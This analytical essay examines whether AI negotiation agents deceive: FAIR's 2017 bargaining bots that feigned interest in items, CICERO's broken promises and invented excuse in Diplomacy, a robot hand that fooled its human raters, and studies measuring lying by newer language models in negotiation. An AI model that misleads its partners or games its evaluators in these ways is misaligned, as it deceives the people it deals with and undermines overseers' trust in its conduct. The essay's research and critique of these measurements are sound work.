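Park and colleagues included the 2017 study in their survey as an example of learned deception. They described the agent's "deceptive plan" as feigning interest in some items so that it could later pretend to compromise. They also wrote that the researchers "admitted" that their system had learned to deceive, but Lewis and colleagues had presented the behaviour as evidence of sophisticated negotiation. Lewis and colleagues published one example and didn't report how often the behaviour occurred, which isn't enough to establish a systematic pattern.

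The word "plan" also overstates what the algorithm does. The agent simulated conversations to the end, and some of those simulations may have included giving up the books. But it kept only the best candidate message and started over at its next turn, without storing any intention to concede. If it conceded the books, it did so because that message scored best at that point.

The link between reward and false belief is better documented in another example from the same survey. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using the approval of people who watched it from one camera angle. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. People approved, so the training reinforced the behaviour. Park and colleagues noted that the system learned this without being explicitly aware of a human evaluator.

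In that case, the reward depended on people misreading what they saw. In FAIR's reinforcement learning, the reward came from games against a frozen neural network. Training could make a request for worthless books more likely because of its effect on that network, but never because it had fooled a person. The feigned interest may still meet Park and colleagues' definition, the easiest of these definitions for it to satisfy. Whether it does depends on how often the agents feigned interest and what their partners concluded.

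### Did the agents model their partners' beliefs?

To feign interest deliberately, a negotiator has to consider both what its partner wants and what its partner thinks the negotiator wants. A negotiator could be very good at guessing that its partner values the hats without considering how its own requests look to that partner.

FAIR's network had no component designed to store the partner's values or the partner's beliefs about the agent. It tracked the conversation in the same 128 numbers it used to predict each word.

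However, a network can learn to represent things it wasn't explicitly designed to represent. Suppose people concede more readily once they believe the other player needs the books. A network trained to predict their replies would predict them better if it tracked whether they believed this. Some combination of the 128 numbers in its state could then represent that belief, and the rollouts would use it whenever they simulated the partner's next message.

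This is possible, but simpler rules could often produce the same predictions. The network might learn that people tend to write "deal" after an offer that gives them most of the items, or after a player reduces a large demand. Either rule could make a large opening claim score well in the simulations without the network representing why people respond that way.

Researchers could look for an implicit representation of the partner's values or beliefs with a probe, a small model trained to recover a particular fact from a network's internal state. Values would be easier to probe for, because the dataset records them for both players. It doesn't record beliefs, so researchers would have to ask players about them during the game or estimate them. Even a successful probe would show only that the information was present. To find out whether the agent used it, researchers would have to change that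 part of the state and see whether the agent's messages changed. Lewis and colleagues reported no such probing.

How much such evidence matters depends partly on what a belief is. Park and colleagues discuss functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system, not by what the system is made of. On one version, a system has a belief if it is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if that belief were true. It is then reasonable to attribute beliefs to a system when doing so helps explain its behaviour. On a stricter version, the system also needs internal representations that can be true or false and cause it to act.

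The looser version makes it easier to say that FAIR's agent had beliefs, but "it wanted the person to think that it needed the books" would still have to predict the agent's behaviour better than "it usually asks for nearly everything". The two printed openings in which the agent offers the balls in exchange for the rest fit both explanations equally well, and the second is simpler.

An experiment with explicit belief modelling shows what FAIR's design left out. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023), Alon, Schulz and colleagues simulated a buyer and a seller. The buyer first picks an apple or an orange, at a cost that depends on how far away each one is. The seller watches, infers which fruit the buyer prefers and sets prices for a second purchase. The simplest seller makes this inference with Bayes' rule:

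$$p(r \mid a_1) \propto p(a_1 \mid r, d)\,p(r)$$

Here $r$ stands for the buyer's preferences, $a_1$ for the first choice and $d$ for the distances. A more sophisticated buyer uses a model of this seller to work out what each choice would lead it to infer. In simplified notation, the value of a first choice is

$$Q(a_1) = r(a_1) - d(a_1) + \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(a_3) - m(a_3, a_1)\,\big]$$

where $a_3$ is the later purchase and $m(a_3, a_1)$ is the price the seller sets after seeing $a_1$. The buyer may therefore pick the fruit it likes less in order to get a better price on the other one later. A more sophisticated seller anticipates this and treats the buyer's first choice with suspicion.

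The researchers gave the agents the ability to reason about each other but did not reward deception itself. The deception emerged because the buyers were maximising their own payoff. The buyer's reasoning includes an identifiable step that calculates what the seller will infer. FAIR's rollouts skip that step and go directly from the agent's message to a plausible reply.

Alon and colleagues call deception "model-based" when it targets another agent's inferences, and "model-free" when a system has found it by trial and error. They put AlphaGo's ruses in the model-free group because it simulates its opponent's moves through self-play and has no explicit model of the opponent. FAIR's agent would probably belong there too. Such a system can mislead people, but this is not evidence that it has formed hypotheses about their beliefs.

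### What was learned, and when

Even if the agents deceived, whether they "learnt" to do so is a separate question. Lewis and colleagues suggested that the rollouts might have selected the deceptive messages. If so, the agent chose them while bargaining, after training had finished.

Rollouts do not change the network, so an agent that stopped using them would go back to sampling messages from it, and might rarely produce the deceptive one. A chess program that finds a sacrifice by searching ahead has not learned that sacrifice, although it may have learned to recognise a good position. Similarly, the planner used learned predictions of how people reply, but it found the tactic by comparing ten drafts.

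The three possible sources of the feigned interest therefore support different parts of the researchers' claim.

| Source of the tactic | Acquired in training? | Result of pursuing points? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying people | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Selection by rollouts | Only the predictions behind it | Yes |

The claim that the agents learned to deceive by trying to achieve their goals would be fully justified only if they learned to feign interest through reinforcement learning. That stage of training is also the closest to the mechanism in the functional definition. In the evolutionary model that Fallis and Lewis describe, a signal becomes more common when its payoff is above average. FAIR's training similarly made the learner's words more likely when its score was above a running average. If claiming worthless items had raised the score by misleading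 the partner, this training could have reinforced it, but the printed example can't show whether that happened.

The phrase "without any explicit human design" is easier to defend, because nobody at FAIR wrote a rule telling the agents to ask for things they didn't want. But the researchers did leave room for the tactic by designing a game in which any item worthless to one player is valuable to the other, and a score that didn't depend on how a player won its points.

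### Is it deception if everyone expects bluffing?

One could also argue that pretending to want something is an ordinary part of bargaining, and that an expected move deceives nobody. The philosopher Thomas Carson made a related argument about lying in 2010, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He noted that negotiators in the United States commonly misstate their positions. On his definition, a false statement is a lie only if the speaker explicitly or implicitly guarantees its truth. If two cynical negotiators routinely misstate their intentions, and each knows that the other knows this, then neither guarantees the truth of a claim about the highest price they can pay, so their false claims are not lies.

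Roy Sorensen does not accept this. He defines lying simply as asserting what one does not believe, and counts such a falsehood by a negotiator as a bald-faced lie. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* quotes an executive who raised the same problem: "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?"

Carson's argument doesn't settle the question about FAIR's agent, because the agent's offer wasn't a lie. To show that it wasn't deception either, one would have to show that the person's expectations stopped it from misleading them. In the Bayesian example, their expectations did this only when they expected the claim equally often whether or not the player wanted the books. Someone who expects some bluffing can still be misled by a particular bluff. Fallis and Lewis make the same point about poker, where deception should be possible even if the other player knows it is going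 on.

FAIR's workers were also in a different position from Carson's two cynics. They were strangers playing a short game for small payments, and FAIR had falsely told them that their partner was another person. People in the training dialogues had mostly been honest. If the workers expected the same honesty from this partner, the false information would have made the agent's requests more convincing.

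That false information is the clearest case of deception in the study. The researchers knew it was false and few of the workers appeared to see through it, so it fits the traditional definition, and nobody has to examine a neural network to establish that. The researchers may have had a good methodological reason, since it kept the conditions the same as in the training dialogues, but it was still deception.

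The argument from bluffing is better at showing that the tactic was acceptable than that it wasn't deceptive. The players had agreed to compete for points, knew that each side's values were hidden, and could refuse any offer. In the printed dialogue, the person may have lost 2 points by not holding out for a hat, which probably made no difference to their pay. Few people would think that a serious wrong, even if they were sure the agent had misled its partner.

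### A comparison with CICERO

In 2022, Meta (formerly Facebook) presented CICERO, an agent that played Diplomacy, a board game about conquest in which players negotiate alliances and then choose their moves. Deception is much easier to recognise in Diplomacy than in the 2017 negotiations. Mike Lewis, the first author of the 2017 study, helped develop CICERO.

This time the researchers emphasised honesty. They wrote that they had trained CICERO to be "largely honest and helpful", and Lewis said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. They used a "truthful" subset of the human data and trained the agent to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make.

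Park and colleagues disagreed after examining game transcripts. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there, then told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another case, it agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. When an infrastructure failure took CICERO offline for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

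The North Sea case is the strongest evidence of deception of the three. CICERO had already arranged the invasion when it offered England protection, so a later change of plan can't explain the promise. The demilitarised zone is weak evidence that CICERO's promise was dishonest when made, because CICERO may have changed its plans before breaking it. The girlfriend was plainly made up, but CICERO had learned from messages written by people, and one excuse doesn't show a strategy.

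FAIR's 2017 example has no such contradiction. The agent asked for some books, stopped asking for them and never said what they were worth to it. CICERO, however, made promises that readers could compare with what it told other players and with its later moves. Readers can therefore say with some confidence that CICERO misled England, even if they are unsure what, if anything, it believed about England's state of mind.

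## How deception in bargaining dialogue can be measured

Lewis and colleagues did not record what the agents' partners believed, so their study can't show whether the feigned interest misled anyone. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how each conversation changed a listener's beliefs. They tested eight language models on FAIR's game, which they called Deal or No Deal, and on three other tasks: a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, and a charity worker asking for a donation.

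### A speaker, a listener and a judge

Two language models hold each conversation. One, the speaker, has private information and may deceive. The other, the listener, has no instructions to deceive or to suspect deception. A third model, the judge, reads the conversation and the true facts, then answers questions about the conversation.

The researchers compared four sets of instructions for the speaker:

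- **Default:** the rules of the task and nothing more.
- **Deceptive:** lie to the other agent in order to score more.
- **Utilitarian:** maximise the score "at all costs".
- **Truthful:** be honest about preferences while still trying to score well.

(The game differed slightly from FAIR's. As the paper describes it, the values of one book, one hat and one ball add up to 10, whereas FAIR made the whole pool worth 10. The scores are therefore not comparable with those of the 2017 agents.)

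### Five measures

Three of the measures depend on the judge's opinion of the speaker's messages:

- **Deception count:** the share of messages that the judge thinks the speaker intended to be deceptive.
- **Deception rating:** the average mark for deceptiveness, from 1 to 5.
- **Falsehood count:** the share of messages that, in the judge's view, give deliberately false information.

The other two measures depend on the listener's beliefs, which a model estimates before the speaker's first message and again after each message. Each fact is 1 if true and 0 if false, so the truth and the listener's beliefs are both lists of numbers. The distance between two lists is the sum of the differences between their entries.

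Deceptive regret is the average change in the listener's beliefs per message:

$$R_{\text{regret}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert b_t - b_{t-1} \rVert_1$$

Belief misalignment is the change in the distance from the truth, divided by the number of messages:

$$R_{\text{misalignment}} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

$\phi$ is the truth, $b_0$ is what the listener believed at the start, and $b_n$ is what they believed after the last of the speaker's $n$ messages. The result is positive if the listener ended further from the truth than they started, and negative if they ended closer to it.

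The direction of a belief change matters because honest information changes beliefs too. In one of the researchers' examples, a seller truthfully describes every feature of a house to a buyer, who starts with two false beliefs and ends with none. Deceptive regret is 2, near the top of its usual range for that task, while belief misalignment is −0.67.

Judging messages one at a time can also miss deception. In another example, a shop's support agent answers questions about a laptop's touchscreen by mentioning a "responsive panel". The deception count is zero because no message is plainly false, but the customer ends up with three false beliefs out of five. The researchers report a belief misalignment of 0.6 for this conversation, which is the final distance divided by the number of facts. Their formula for belief misalignment calculates something else, so they use the term inconsistently.

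### The 2017 dialogue, measured

In the printed example of feigned interest, the agent valued only the hats, so the truth for books, hats and ball is (0, 1, 0). The agent opened by offering the ball for everything else, which would suggest (1, 1, 0) to a trusting listener. That is a distance of 1 from the truth, because the listener is wrong about the books. The agent then asked only for the hats. If the listener now concludes (0, 1, 0), the distance falls to 0 before they accept the deal.

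The formula also requires the person's beliefs before the opening, which nobody recorded. The table shows three possibilities.

| Person's starting beliefs | Starting distance | Misalignment after the opening | Misalignment after the second request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already correct: (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even odds on each item: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| The agent wants everything: (1, 1, 1) | 2 | −1 | −1 |

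The opening counts as deceptive only in the first row and no longer counts after the second request. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that adding up the changes message by message gives the same total, because the intermediate distances cancel out. A speaker who creates a false belief, benefits from it and then corrects it would score zero.

The person started with even odds on each item, so the opening made their belief about the books worse by 0.5. But it also correctly suggested that the agent wanted the hats and not the ball, which improved those two beliefs by 0.5 each. The total is -0.5, a net improvement, even though the person was misled about the books. Feigned interest concerns one item, so a researcher looking for it would need a separate score for that item.

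The second request might not have corrected the belief about the books, because the person could have concluded that the agent wanted both books and hats but needed the hats more. The final distance would then still be 1. Feigned interest works only if the partner interprets the concession this way.

The falsehood count for this dialogue should be zero, because the agent never misstated what anything was worth to it. Up to the deal, a judge would count one message in two as deceptive if they regarded the opening as an attempt to deceive, and none otherwise.

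### What the bargaining results show

The paper's abstract reports deception in about 26% of turns by default and a rate of 43% for models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model according to people's judgments of its answers. It also reports a 77.6% reduction after further training. None of these figures is specific to bargaining.

The 26% matches the average deception count across the four tasks.

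| Task | Deception count | Belief misalignment, rescaled to 0–1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House showing | 36.4% | 0.42 |
| Nutrition advice | 12.4% | 0.41 |
| Charity | 17.0% | 0.51 |
| Deal or No Deal | 39.5% | 0.36 |

Bargaining comes out as the most deceptive task on the first measure and the least deceptive on the second.

The rescaling makes the second column hard to interpret. For the house task, the original scores generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the researchers rescaled that range linearly, a score of 0.67 would mean no change in accuracy, and the average of 0.42 would correspond to about −0.37 on the original scale. Buyers' beliefs would then have moved closer to the truth on average, even though 0.42 looks like 42% deception. The paper doesn't give the original range for the bargaining game, so the 0.36 could mean that listeners became better informed or worse informed.

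The source of the 43% is less clear. It is probably a belief misalignment score rather than a share of turns, since the six models with such training averaged 0.41 on that measure across the tasks. In the bargaining game alone, those six averaged 0.30, and the two models without the training averaged 0.32. Abdulhai and colleagues wrote that instruction-tuned models often become more deceptive in this game, but in their own results the score fell from 0.33 to 0.16 for one of the two Llama pairs and did not change for the other.

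The instructions had an odd effect on bargaining. Seven of the eight models have results for all four versions, and their averages are:

| Instructions to the speaker | Average belief misalignment |
| --- | --- |
| Default | 0.31 |
| Deceptive | 0.43 |
| Utilitarian | 0.43 |
| Truthful | 0.43 |

Telling the models to be honest raised the score as much as telling them to lie. The researchers noticed that truthful instructions often backfired and suggested that the models might be overcorrecting. Another possibility is that in this game the measure mostly reflects how clearly a speaker reveals what it wants, which is different from honesty. (The paper's text also claims that utilitarian instructions markedly reduced misalignment in this game, whereas its results by model show an increase for seven of the eight.)

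The 77.6% reduction comes from the house task alone. The researchers trained a small Llama model with a reward for low belief misalignment, and its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. The drop is large, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The trained model's task reward was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53. Supervised training on filtered dialogues reduced misalignment to 0.25 with almost no loss of task reward.

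They reported no such training for bargaining, where the same reward would create another problem. It could train an agent to reveal its values, because doing so can lower a partner's belief misalignment, but an honest negotiator has no duty to reveal them.

### Agreement with human judgments

To choose among the measures, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate the deceptiveness of 60 dialogues, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then calculated each measure's linear correlation with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

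| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Belief misalignment | 0.79 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.74 |
| Deception count | 0.67 |
| Falsehood count | 0.61 |
| Deception rating | 0.58 |

Belief misalignment had the highest correlation, 0.79, but not by a wide margin. If each dialogue counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the correlations for the next two measures. Deceptive regret ranked second, which is surprising because it gives a high score to anyone who changes the listener's mind, truthfully or not. The researchers gave no separate correlation for the 15 bargaining dialogues, which would be too few to rank the measures for that game.

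### How far to trust the judge and the listener

The belief measures are only as accurate as the model's estimates of what the listener thinks, and a bad estimate can decide the result. In one of the researchers' examples, a charity worker spends a whole conversation promoting a planned community kitchen. The donor's estimated beliefs are at a distance of 2 from the truth at the start and still at 2 just before the last estimate. The distance then jumps to 4, partly because the model estimates that the donor no longer believes in the kitchen. The conversation's score of 0.25 comes entirely from this jump.

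The formal listener is also unusually trusting. It assumes that anything the speaker states is true with probability $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small. In the earlier invented example, a request for the books raised a moderately wary person's belief that the other player valued them from 70% to 88%. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the trusting listener treats the request as a statement, its belief rises from 70% to about 95%.

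In the bargaining game, the two models reached agreement in 99.8% of their conversations. People walked away from FAIR's strongest agent far more often, and a partner who is willing to leave may also be more likely to doubt what the other side says. The eight speaker models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, and the newest came out in 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models people were using by the time the paper appeared.

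### Measurements on newer models

More recent systems also mislead each other when they bargain, at least according to language models used as judges. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of language models haggle over groceries such as rice and soap. Each side had a reservation price, the worst price it should accept. In some conditions one side knew both prices and the other knew only its own. GPT-5.2 rated the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying.

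| Seller knows both prices, buyer only its own | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller's honesty | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Buyer's credulity | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Seller's share of the possible gain | 28% | 41% |
| Buyer's share of the possible gain | 69% | 59% |

The sellers misled their partners and still did worse. The same happened when the buyer was the informed side, and in all five models tested. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side opened with an extreme price and the informed side made concessions towards it. A low honesty score is not evidence that the deception benefited the deceiver, which functional definitions of deception also require.

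The study also compared one network's honesty before and after training on its score, which FAIR did not do. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to maximise its own profit against a fixed copy of itself, with no reward for deception. Trained buyers moved the price in their favour by about 45% of the possible gain, and their honesty fell by 0.35 points. Trained sellers' honesty fell by up to 0.72 points.

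This makes it more plausible that reward alone could have encouraged feigned interest in 2017, though the game and the network were very different. However, part of the measured fall in honesty may be the judge's reaction to tough offers. In a printed comparison from a run that trained both roles together, the model's messages were nearly identical before and after training, and equally bland, but its prices had become much harsher.

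Alongside their tests with students, Zhu and colleagues ran a competition between language models, in which the judges did not know which model they were rating. The rate of lying was about 11% for Grok 4, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. It was often higher when the models negotiated only a price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in those over price alone, where claims about costs or rival quotes are hard to check.

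Models that lied more than their opponents won slightly more of the value created by the deal, about 1.9 percentage points for a difference of one standard deviation in lying. This association may not be causal, since models that lie more may also bargain harder in other ways. The researchers checked their judges against other models and human annotators, but acknowledged that some bias might remain.

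Another approach labels deception without a judge having to interpret the wording. In a sales task from *The Point of No Return* (2026), a buyer asks about a possible problem with the item for sale. The seller replies in ordinary language and separately chooses whether to disclose or conceal the problem, and that choice determines the label. The label doesn't record whether the buyer was fooled. The method also requires a game with a built-in choice to disclose or conceal, which FAIR's game lacks.

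### What it would take to measure the 2017 agents

The true value of an item to the agent would be easier to establish for FAIR's agents than for most language models. Their value functions specify it exactly, so a researcher would need no judge to confirm that the books were worth nothing to the agent. Data on what the human partners believed is missing. To collect it, someone would have to retrain the four systems from the released code, have them bargain with people again, and ask those people which items they thought the agent wanted.

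A researcher would have to ask the person what they think the agent wants before its opening message, because the result depends so heavily on their starting beliefs. The most important time to ask again would be just before the person accepts or refuses a deal, when a false belief can still affect the outcome. Asking after every message might make people suspicious, so a researcher could instead show other people conversations cut off at different points and ask what the agent seemed to want. These readers would have no points at stake, so their beliefs would only approximate the players'.

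The score should cover only the items that are worthless to the agent, so that honest signals about other items can't cancel out feigned interest. If scores varied about as much as they did for the language models (a standard deviation of around 0.2), detecting a difference of 0.05 between two systems would take roughly 250 conversations with each. FAIR held out 252 scenarios, but not all of them would give the agent a worthless item, so some would need to be reused. Human pairs should play the same scenarios for comparison.
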